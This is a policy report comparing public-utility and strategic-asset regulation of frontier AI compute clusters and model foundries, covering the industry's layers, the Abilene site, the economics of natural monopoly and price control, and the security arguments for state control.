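# Frontier AI compute and model foundries as utilities or strategic assets, and what each would mean for access

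## AI compute, model foundries and the two ways of regulating them

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Specialised chips supply it, and the largest clusters of these chips now need about as much electricity as a city. A few companies use such clusters to train frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time.

Governments have long handled private businesses this important as public utilities or as strategic assets. Public utility regulation imposes a duty to serve, equal treatment of customers and price controls on essential services with weak competition, as it did with railways and telephone companies. A strategic asset, such as enriched uranium, is something that a state restricts, protects or directs because national security depends on it. A frontier data centre could fall under either set of rules, or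 some of each, and the choice affects who can rent the machines, who can build a frontier model and who can use it.

### From chips to applications

Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, described the AI industry to a US Senate subcommittee as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing in data centres, models, and applications. Each layer depends on the ones below it, and the data centres also need electricity, water for cooling and fibre-optic cable. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University centre, calls this an oversimplification, but it is good enough for following one model from start to finish.

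Nvidia and a few other companies design chips that do a very large number of simple calculations at once. Cloud companies and AI developers buy these chips by the hundred thousand and link them in data centers. A large group of linked chips that can train one model together is called a training cluster.

The developer then starts with a model whose weights, the numbers that determine what it does, are more or less random. It runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, and after each batch the chips adjust the weights to make the model's predictions slightly better. This takes weeks or months and is followed by further training on particular tasks. The result is a file of weights. Anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model, so the file is worth guarding as well as the building.

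Some developers keep a model's weights private and sell its output over the internet, usually through an interface that other companies' software can call. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Other firms build applications on both kinds of model.

Answering users' requests, which the industry calls inference, also takes compute, often in the same data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. Final training runs took less than half of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the rest went to experiments and other research. A rule that covered only final training runs would probably leave out most of the computing done in these data centres.

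### A frontier cluster in Texas

OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is an example of the second layer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November 2026, estimates that the computing hardware there can draw 824 megawatts and that the site cost $31.2 billion. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

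The chips number about 400,000. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips, and Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure* reports earlier deliveries of more than 96,000 GB200 chips. Together they have the peak performance of about a million H100s, the older Nvidia chip usually used for comparison.

These are estimates based on satellite pictures, permits and company statements. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The firmest figure for Abilene comes from Oracle, which said on 10 September that six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, had been handed over to the customer. Epoch AI infers from the pace of construction that the last two are running. Even counting all eight buildings, Epoch AI ranks Abilene third by power among known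 sites, behind Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts, and an Amazon site in Indiana. These figures will soon be out of date, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

The companies involved matter more here than the size. Crusoe (2025), a builder of data centres, announced that it was funding the Abilene buildings through a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle owns the chips inside, and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe designed the eight buildings to share one network, so a very large part of the site could in principle work on one model, though an operator could also split it among many jobs.

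OpenAI is the model foundry in this arrangement. A model foundry is an organisation that trains large general models from scratch, which others then use or adapt. "AI lab" and "model provider" are more common names for it. (A chip foundry is a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs.) OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies, whereas Google and Meta each run a foundry in-house and own many chips. Because the company that trains a model is often not the one that owns the data centre, a law written for one may not cover the other.

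### What each regime involves

*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes the first regime, public utility regulation. Public utilities tend to be services rather than goods and inputs to many other activities, and something usually limits competition among them. Legislatures have classed grain elevators and slaughterhouses as public utilities, as well as electricity and water, more by analogy than by applying a checklist. Whether compute and models meet the legal tests is a question for economic theory. Regulation aims not only to keep prices low but also to get infrastructure built, keep it reliable, and stop its owner from favouring some of the businesses that depend on it over others.

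That last goal has a long history in communications. The 1846 bylaws of Samuel Morse's telegraph company included the rule that "the first to come shall be first served", as Ramzanali recounts, and states then wrote the principle into law. In 1968 the US telecommunications regulator ruled that AT&T could not discriminate against other firms' equipment on its telephone network. Many people credit that decision with allowing the modem to develop. Sitaraman and Ramzanali both work at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which favours utility-style rules for AI, but their account of what a utility is does not depend on that preference.

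The strategic view starts from rivalry between states. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead. If they are right, the customer's interest in a fair price matters less than how much compute a country and its allies have, who else gets any, and whether an enemy can steal or destroy it.

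The table shows the two regimes in their pure forms. The right-hand column combines ways that states tend to treat weapons technology and similar goods, and no single statute contains all of it.

| | Public utility | Strategic asset |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Firms that a regulator licenses; often few, sometimes one per area | Firms and staff that pass a security check, or the state alone |
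| Who sets prices | A regulator approves or caps them, or requires equal prices for similar customers | The state and its suppliers, by contract; sellers set prices where private sales remain |
| Is there a duty to serve? | Yes, on equal terms for all comers | No; the seller may have a duty to refuse, and state orders can come first |
| What is secret | Rather little: the firm publishes its terms and opens its books to the regulator | Potentially designs, capabilities, security measures and the identity of customers |
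| Who decides in a dispute | A commission, after a hearing, with appeal to the courts | A ministry or security agency, often with limited review by the courts |
| What happens to foreigners | They can usually buy the service; the law may limit their ownership of the firm | They need a licence or face a ban; allies may get better terms |

Real regimes can mix the two approaches. Morse's bylaws set an early utility rule of first come, first served, but made a strategic exception for government messages in "great public emergencies".

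### Designation and state ownership

People often confuse two other ideas with these regimes. One is critical infrastructure designation, which officially recognises that a sector's failure would harm the country. It brings protection and coordination but not necessarily control. Britain announced in 2024 that it would designate data centres as critical infrastructure, and the European Union's NIS2 rules put heightened security and resilience obligations on cloud and data-centre providers. Neither measure stops a company from choosing its customers or setting its prices.

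Jabbour, in *When data centres become targets*, argues for wider use of designation after Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* similarly warns that such sites will attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Jabbour calls compute both a "foundational national utility" and strategic infrastructure. But the measures Jabbour proposes, such as plans for several sites failing at once and emergency permission to move data across borders, are about surviving an attack. None would oblige a data centre to serve anybody. When a politician calls AI "a utility", it is worth checking whether they are also proposing a duty to serve or price controls.

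State ownership alone does not settle who gets access, because a government that owns a cluster can open it to every university in the country or reserve it for its intelligence agencies. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* summarises several papers on ownership with open access. One covers government-led AI programmes in nine countries. Another proposes turning data centres stranded by an AI crash into a public cloud. In a third, Joel Dodge argues that the US president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards national defence, to acquire the hardware for a public cloud, which would be close to a utility.

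### Four kinds of access

"Access to AI" can mean at least four things, and a good deal of confusion comes from arguing about one while meaning another.

Permission to operate is the most basic requirement for a frontier cluster. By July 2026 more than 100 US municipalities and the state of New York had enacted moratoriums on data centres, according to Ramzanali. A company with enough money and chips still cannot build where a moratorium is in force. Governments can also license the company instead of the site. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, argues for this in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026). Her framework would license AI companies much as the government charters banks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

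Renting compute is different because the tenant needs no site of its own. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, SpaceXAI trains its own models and owns the chips at that Memphis site, but its rival Anthropic has had the use of all of them since a private agreement in May 2026. Under a pure utility regime, Anthropic could have demanded service on the same terms as any other customer, while under a pure strategic regime a government office would have had to approve it as a tenant.

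Most people and firms only want to use a finished model. Windsurf, a start-up, built its programming tool partly on Anthropic's Claude models. When press reports suggested that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic, which also sold a competing tool, curtailed Windsurf's access to the leading Claude models. Ramzanali uses the case to argue that Congress should consider barring model providers from unreasonable discrimination among similar customers. Anthropic's decision is understandable, since few companies would gladly supply a rival's subsidiary, but a common carrier (a business that must serve all comers on equal terms) could not have curtailed Windsurf's access for that reason.

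Lastly, outsiders may want to inspect a model, for research or for oversight. Ramzanali describes the current American system as voluntary, with companies testing their own models and working with agencies case by case, and would replace it with compulsory government testing before release. Researchers can download the weights of an open-weight model and study them directly without anyone's permission.

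A single rule can increase one kind of access and reduce another. Compulsory testing gives government inspectors access they now lack, but it delays customers' use of the model. If developers could not publish the weights of a model that failed, academic researchers could not inspect it as they now inspect open-weight models. Ramzanali insists that no testing requirement should amount to a ban on open-weight models. The risks that testing finds would then need another remedy, and a developer cannot recall weights once others have copied them.

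Utility regulation has a similar tension. Sitaraman lists preventing destructive competition among its traditional goals, and regulators have often pursued that goal by limiting how many firms may enter a market. Every customer gets a right to service, but the company providing it faces few competitors. Applied to frontier models, this approach could let more people use models but fewer companies train them, so people who want to use a model and people who want to found a company that trains one may prefer different laws.

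### Why the layers need separate answers

Both regimes can operate at once, and in electricity they already do. State utility commissions are utility regulation in its most traditional form, and PYMNTS's *State Utility Regulators Emerge as Key Gatekeepers for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) reports that they have become important in deciding where companies build AI data centres. In April 2026, President Trump issued two determinations under the Defense Production Act, one on grid infrastructure and one on large-scale energy infrastructure. Sofi's *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout* (2026) takes these determinations as its starting point. The same data centre can therefore wait on a state commission for its connection while the federal government uses defence powers to get the equipment made.

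More combinations of the two regimes are possible further up the stack. A government could license chip exports for security reasons, require cloud companies to rent to all domestic customers, and leave models alone, or it could do nearly the reverse. Sitaraman, writing only about utility rules, separates the question of which layers warrant regulation from the question of which tools suit each layer. The strategic regime adds a second set of tools for every layer.

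At Abilene, for example, a duty to rent out compute on equal terms would fall on Oracle, and OpenAI might have to share a site that it now has to itself. A duty to offer models on equal terms would fall on OpenAI and leave Oracle's business unchanged. A rule on guarding model weights would bind both companies, because OpenAI's weights are on Oracle's machines while its models run. Rules at one layer can also limit the effect of rules at another. A start-up with a legal right to buy from a model provider gains little if the provider cannot get enough chips to serve it, which may depend on a security rule two layers down.

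## Economic theory: do compute and models qualify as public utilities?

A duty on Oracle to rent out the Abilene chips on equal terms would make economic sense only if renting out chips resembles the businesses that utility law has usually covered. Sitaraman finds that those businesses provide an input to many activities, sell a service rather than a good, and face limited competition. These features can serve as a test. Customers cannot trade a service among themselves, which gives its provider some power over them. Competition may be limited because one or a few firms can efficiently serve everybody (natural monopoly or oligopoly), or because a service gains value as more people use it (network effects). It may also be limited because switching is so expensive that customers are stuck with one seller, which Sitaraman calls a functional monopoly, or because the firms in a layer have to connect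 with each other, as postal services do across borders.

### Chips, cloud computing and models

Everything else in AI depends on chips, and few markets are more concentrated. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at 80 to 95%. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures those chips, and it depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the smallest circuits. But a chip is a good that a buyer can store, move or resell, so Nvidia has less control over a customer after the sale than a power company has. A critic of *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) raises another objection, that utilities are near their customers and the AI supply chain is not. A US commission could order Nvidia to treat American customers equally, but it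 has little authority over a factory in Taiwan.

Cloud computing fits much better. It is a service, unused chip-hours can't be stored, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market. Sitaraman and Narechania describe how those firms make leaving expensive through multi-year contracts and egress fees, which are charges for moving data out. Frontier clusters are harder to classify, because utility law developed around businesses that served the public at large, and Abilene has one tenant. It is more like a power plant that a factory owner commissioned for the factory than an electricity grid. A regulator would first have to decide that it should be open to other customers.

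For models, the answer depends on how the foundry releases them. Access to a closed model is a service by the strictest definition, because customers cannot store or resell the tokens they buy (Du, 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*). Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and foundries charge for them by the million. No seller controls who runs an open-weight model. Both kinds of model are inputs to many businesses. Ramzanali told the Senate that AI companies made up as much as 90% of recent batches of start-ups at the accelerator Y Combinator.

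It is doubtful that foundries face the limits on competition typical of public utilities. They don't need to interconnect, because someone using Claude is no worse off if a colleague uses ChatGPT. The case for treating models as utilities therefore has to rest on the foundries' costs or on customers' difficulty in switching providers.

### Natural monopoly and the cost of training

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply everything that customers want at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. If C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, the condition is

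C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

for every way of dividing the market's output between two firms, and likewise for more than two. Prices do not come into it, and neither does the number of firms now in the market.

Foundries seem to meet this condition easily. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving it costs $1 per million tokens. If customers want 500 trillion tokens a year, one foundry can supply them for $1.5 billion. Two foundries would together spend $2.5 billion, two thirds more, because each trains its own model. Sitaraman and Narechania argue that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly even under narrow definitions.

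A second foundry adds proportionally less cost in a larger market. At 10 quadrillion tokens a year, one foundry would spend $11 billion and two would spend $12 billion between them. One foundry is still cheaper, so the condition holds, but the second adds only 9% to the total, and competition would need to cut prices or improve models only a little to justify that. The larger market size is the realistic one. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, report that OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models, handled 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026, which is about 8.5 quadrillion a year through that marketplace alone.

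High fixed costs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because serving costs do not stay at $1. Du notes that serving costs fall as a foundry uses its hardware more fully, until it reaches capacity. After that, the incumbent has to build another cluster, just as an entrant would. Some of the second billion dollars also buys variety rather than a copy of the first model. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that no single model dominated across uses, and that models with similar benchmark scores led in different applications.

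The best reply is that training costs have grown along with the market. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that a frontier model cost about $100 million to train and predicted $5–10 billion per run by 2025–2026. If two equal foundries each put half their compute into research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025, and that work overlapped completely, a merger would save a quarter of their combined compute. This is an upper bound, since rival laboratories do not run identical experiments, but it is well above 9%.

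However, an entrant may not have to spend as much as the incumbent. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that each extra dollar of training was already buying less advantage over open competitors. Du compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at an estimated $340 million, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at $5.4 million, and attributes the gap to a design that needed far less computation. The two models were not equally capable, so the comparison overstates the savings. Still, a natural monopoly is not very secure if rivals can get fairly close for a fraction of the money. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, see fierce competition among foundries, but also economies of scale and scope that may concentrate the market later.

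### Competition between models

Model prices have fallen fast. Demirer and colleagues found that models that were state of the art in 2023 had become about a thousand times cheaper by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues, who held capability and speed constant, put the fall at 71% a year from early 2024 to October 2026. Nearly all of the fall came from customers moving to new models that offered more capability per dollar, rather than from sellers cutting prices on existing models.

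Du estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but finds no steady decline for flagship models. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and DeepSeek soon offered a competitor at $0.55. Du concludes that OpenAI's price had reflected market power rather than cost. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because DeepSeek may have sold at a loss. But the premium for reasoning models persisted, and in the quarter after DeepSeek's launch they again cost 23 times as much as other models in Du's data.

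Du also measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Four firms hold 81% of the market. Du calls an index of 2,086 "moderately concentrated", using a threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, but the market is still highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800.

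Those few firms do compete. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from rival firms take about four fifths of what it loses. A developer's new model can also displace its old one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, but four weeks after Anthropic released a successor, it had only a quarter of that share left. A foundry that keeps releasing good models can therefore lead the market for longer than any one of them.

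OpenRouter customers can switch models by changing one line of text, yet Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their business. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores but had under 30% of tokens. *State of AI* (2026) reports that a model priced 10% lower gets only 0.5–0.7% more use, and infers that the leading closed models keep their pricing power. That inference is shaky because better models tend to cost more, so a comparison across models mixes the effects of price and quality. When Demirer and colleagues compared daily prices across companies serving the same model, they found that a 10% price increase reduced a seller's use by slightly more than 10%.

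The balance then shifted in 2026. Closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories had 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The two figures cover slightly different groups, and total usage of the laboratories' models kept growing. Even so, many customers who had seemed attached to expensive models were willing to use cheap ones.

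This evidence is quite limited because OpenRouter attracts software developers who want the freedom to switch, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and leaves out big companies with negotiated contracts and consumer products such as ChatGPT. Lock-in is probably worse in those parts of the market. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which a company that adapts a foundry's AI model for its own users gains experience that makes the AI model harder to leave, but the foundry's hold weakens if the company can use that experience with a competing foundry's model. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) predicts that foundries will respond to thin margins on models by embedding their own applications in customers' daily work, where switching costs are higher.

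Foundries look like a contested oligopoly, which is a weak basis for capping the price of models, at least for now. It is a better basis for rules that stop foundries from abusing customers who depend on them and that make it easier for those customers to leave.

### What people mean when they call AI a utility

IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an infrastructure summit in March 2026 that intelligence would become a utility like electricity or water, and that "people buy it from us on a meter". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that he also hopes to make it "too cheap to meter". Altman is describing a business model, and foundries already charge by the token. Customers do not gain a right to service or to a fair price just because their use is metered.

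Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) focuses mainly on safety and jobs. It cites OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats, likens foundation models to electric infrastructure, and calls for a public jobs programme. Evidence about prices has little bearing on the safety argument, since even a very competitive market can sell something dangerous. Utility law is an odd remedy for that danger because its central requirement is that providers serve all comers, although its licensing rules could help.

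In *Will AI become a public utility?* (The Sun Daily, 2026), Reuters columnist Mike Dolan asks whether the big AI companies might eventually become state-run utilities. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to hold 50% of these companies, and President Trump has shown interest in taking stakes. Government shareholdings would give the public part of the profits but would not give customers any right to service, and a government that owned half of a foundry would have some reason to favor high prices.

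Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, is much closer to the legal tradition. In Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), he compares computing power with the American railways. From 1862 Congress gave railway companies land and cheap 30-year loans, and bargained for low rates on government traffic but not on anyone else's. Farmers in towns with a single line could pay twice as much per unit of weight for a short haul as shippers on competitive routes paid for a longer one. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to prohibit such preferences. Wheeler concludes that if public money builds AI infrastructure, the owners should have to offer it on open and fair terms.

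The railway comparison works well for subsidies but less well for geography. A farmer beside a single track had no other way to ship grain, whereas a start-up can send its requests to a data centre a thousand miles away. The telephone is a closer but discouraging parallel. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 tried to open local telephone and cable markets to competitors. *Governing the AI transition* concludes that the advantages of scale prevailed anyway, with AT&T largely reassembling itself after an antitrust case had broken it up in the 1980s. The paper recommends non-discriminatory access to compute and models, overseen by a permanent expert agency.

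The most specific proposal is the ban on unreasonable discrimination that Ramzanali wants for model providers. The version in Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan's *AI Neutrality* would cover access, speed, cost and quality of service, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*. Falling prices do not undermine this proposal. Windsurf's problem was losing an important supplier at short notice, not the price of tokens, and it already used other foundries' models. Such a loss can badly hurt a small firm in any market.

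### What each tool would do

Legislatures can adopt the tools of utility law separately. The tools help different people, so a start-up that builds on other firms' models, a university laboratory and a rival foundry would rank them differently.

An entry certificate is a permit that a firm needs before it can build or sell. Sitaraman and Narechania trace one justification for certificates to the railways, which laid competing tracks at great expense and then undercut each other's prices until they went bankrupt or merged. Certificates might give a start-up fewer but steadier suppliers. A university would need a certificate or an exemption to train a large model. A rival foundry would suffer most, because it would have to persuade a regulator that the market needed another model while the incumbents argued that it did not. Du dates the start of serious price competition to May 2024 and names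 DeepSeek's arrival as one of the causes. A regulator deciding whether the market needed another model would probably not have predicted that effect.

A duty to serve every paying customer is easier to meet for model weights than for chips. A foundry can license its weights to one more company without taking anything from the others, but a cloud company with a full cluster cannot take on another foundry without removing an existing customer. Wheeler's description of computing capacity as "non-rivalrous", meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, therefore fits weights but not chips. A duty to serve at the cloud layer needs a rule for rationing capacity or an obligation to build more. With such a rule, the rival foundry gains the most, since it could demand room on a frontier cluster. The start-up gains a supplier that cannot drop it. The university gains a right to buy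 compute that it may be unable to afford, unless the regulator also makes richer customers subsidise poorer ones, as electricity regulators have done for rural homes. Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, observes that access to a technology often turns from a privilege into a right once people cannot take part in society without it. Legislatures have paid for such subsidies at roughly that point.

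A non-discrimination rule is milder. The seller may refuse whole categories of customer but must treat similar customers alike. It must also charge them equal prices, because otherwise it could shut out a competitor by quoting an absurdly high price. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, a speaker at an event run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI claims that cloud companies already favour firms they have invested in over start-ups. A strict rule would end that and stop Google from giving its own foundry priority access to Google's chips. It could also hurt universities, because free credits for academics are a form of discrimination, though presumably a reasonable one.

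The hard case is a rival foundry that wants to buy access to a model. Developers can train a cheaper model to imitate a better one's answers, a technique called distillation. A regulator would have to decide whether a foundry may refuse a customer who is likely to copy its product. Allowing refusal protects incumbents, but forbidding it discourages anyone from paying to develop the original.

Separating business lines removes the conflict of interest instead of policing it. The law could bar cloud companies from owning foundries, or bar foundries from selling applications that compete with their customers' products. Congress took a similar approach in 1935 when it broke up the holding companies that controlled much of the electricity industry (Phenomenal World, 2026). Sitaraman and Narechania favour separating cloud computing from the layers above it, partly because inspectors can easily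 see whether a company is in a forbidden business. A start-up would no longer compete with its own supplier, and a university would notice little difference. An independent foundry would get a cloud provider that doesn't own a rival, but it might lose an investor. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which also trains on Amazon's chips, and a strict law would presumably end either the investment or the chip supply.

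### A worked example of price control

Traditional price control starts from the seller's costs. The regulator works out how much the firm needs to collect in a year:

revenue requirement = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is the money that investors have put into the plant and not yet recovered through depreciation. The price is the revenue requirement divided by expected sales.

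In an example with made-up inputs, a site with 500,000 chips costs $40 billion to build, including $25 billion for chips and $15 billion for buildings and power equipment. The chips are busy 80% of the time, so the site sells about 3.5 billion chip-hours a year.

| First year | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $1.00bn | $1.00bn |
| Depreciation of chips | $5.00bn | $8.33bn |
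| Depreciation of buildings and power (20 years) | $0.75bn | $0.75bn |
| 9% return on $40bn | $3.60bn | $3.60bn |
| Revenue requirement | $10.35bn | $13.68bn |
| Price per chip-hour | about $2.95 | about $3.90 |

The inputs are realistic enough. The imaginary site costs $80,000 per chip, and Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene come to about $78,000 per chip. Scaled up from Abilene, the site would need roughly a gigawatt of power. A year of electricity at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour would cost about $540 million, leaving $460 million for staff and repairs.

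The 9% return is more debatable. Heatmap calculates that New York's regulators allow the electricity company Con Edison 8.6% a year before taxes on its grid investments, while NRG, a power producer without a guaranteed return, wants 12–15%. AI is surely a riskier business than New York's electricity grid. At a 15% return, the five-year price rises to about $3.64.

The regulator's guess about how long a chip will last matters even more, since it changes the price by about a third. Zhang and colleagues note that investors and the chips' owners publicly disagree about this, and that the owners write chips off over five or six years. If the regulator picks five years but the chips are obsolete after three, the books will still contain $10 billion of chips that hardly anyone wants to rent. Either later customers pay for them, or investors take a loss that the regulator had in effect promised to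 prevent. If the regulator picks three years and the chips last five, early customers overpay and later ones underpay.

Even with a correct guess, the regulated price can rise sharply if customers leave. Under the five-year schedule, the price falls only as the rate base shrinks, from $2.95 in the first year to about $2.36 in the fifth. If newer clusters offer better value in the third year and half the customers leave, the same costs are spread over half as many chip-hours. The formula then gives a price of about $5.30, which would drive more customers away. Electricity companies can usually avoid this spiral because their customers have no other supplier, but customers renting chips may well have one, in which case the regulated price protects nobody.

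Regulating the price per chip-hour would also miss most of what customers care about. Du attributes essentially all of the fall in the cost of tokens to better software and model design, and none of it to cheaper hardware. A cloud company could charge the approved rate while a foundry that rents its chips from the company halved its costs and kept the savings.

The regulator could try to control the price of tokens instead, but a model loses its value faster than a chip does. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model keeps about 4% of its early share of revenue a year later. Its dollar revenue on OpenRouter holds up much better because the whole market there is growing quickly, but it still falls by 67 to 78% when measured against the growth of the largest developers. If a price hearing took a year, most customers would have left the model before the regulator set a fair price. The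 regulator would also have to decide how much of a foundry's research to attribute to that model and how much to the next one, but no developer discloses the split, according to Zhang and colleagues.

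## Security theory: the case for and against state control of frontier AI

Price regulation has little to offer a government that fears a rival will steal a model or a terrorist will misuse one. Writers on security start from those fears. Many of them have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every cognitive task, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Their case for treating clusters and foundries as strategic assets comes down to four premises:

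1. Frontier models give a state a military advantage, or let small groups do mass harm.
2. Only a few sites can train such models.
3. A government can find those sites and guard them.
4. Private owners, left alone, will protect them too little.

A government can protect something without running it, so anyone who draws the usual conclusion that the state should take charge also has to show that milder measures would fail.

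### How well the premises hold up

The first premise has become much easier to defend. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relied partly on hypothetical weapons, such as an AI that could locate every nuclear submarine. A year later, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding software flaws. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, reports in June 2026 suggested that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects comparisons between his chips and atomic bombs because the same chips run video games and medical imaging. That is a good argument against weapons-style controls on every chip, but a weaker one against controls on Mythos.

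The second premise is true of the newest models. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, counts only three or four private organisations that can produce them. The premise is less true of the open-weight models slightly behind the frontier, many of which come from Chinese companies that an American law would not reach.

One problem with the third premise is that an enemy can find anything a regulator can. Satellites can easily see a frontier cluster, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that no current defence protects an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying the site would take three to five times as long as normal construction, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and make later expansion very difficult. Guarding the weights against spies is more feasible, though unpleasant for staff. In *IV. The Project*, part of the 2024 essay series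 *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on leaving the job.

On the fourth, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that all the frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. Outsiders can hardly check this. But foundries have an economic reason to protect their weights too little, because a foundry whose weights are stolen loses some sales while everyone else bears the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop theft by well-resourced states without government help.

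However, the government could help with security without taking over. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that the government could provide strong security to several foundries, or require them to put it in place at their own expense. The foundries would probably comply because so much revenue is at stake. The four premises therefore make a good case for compulsory security standards but a much less complete one for state control.

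### Three forms of state control

The most centralised proposal is a single state-led project. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk reports that this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for the companies involved and a "DX rating", the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must put orders with this rating ahead of their other work.

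Aschenbrenner expects the leading foundries to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. The Defense Department would deal with them much as it deals with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and the project would be under way by 2027 or 2028.

Such a project could shut out everyone else without an explicit ban. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies accept defence contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. If the project's orders absorbed the best chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the president could go that far without Congress or the courts is contested. At Abilene, the government would decide whose training run came first, even if Oracle still owned the chips and OpenAI still existed.

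Aschenbrenner says civilian uses will follow, as Boeing's jet airliner followed its bombers, and expects open-weight models to continue a couple of years behind the frontier. That delay is long for customers, who move on from a model within months.

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) describes a more gradual path, in which the government gains control while the companies keep their owners. Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of measures, including reporting duties, staff vetting, limits on customers, allocation of compute and shareholdings. In their mildest scenario, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of American researchers with huge salaries. In their most severe scenario, the government buys a biotechnology start-up whose AI can design targeted viruses and bans private research of the same kind, but does not take over the rest of the industry.

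An article in the Cairo Review divides a similar path into stages. The government first demands information, then attaches conditions to training and release, and then brings foundries into classified work. The article describes soft nationalisation as "already underway" in the United States, though the term is fairly broad and can cover both a reporting rule and a government-directed laboratory.

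The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for outright nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) because he thinks oligarchs cannot be trusted with a weapon of mass destruction. He attacks a bill promoted by Anthropic that would have regulators block a model if it could harm more than 50 people, and treats the threshold as permission to harm 50. This is unfair, since any such rule needs a threshold, but it is reasonable to worry about companies drafting the rules that will bind them.

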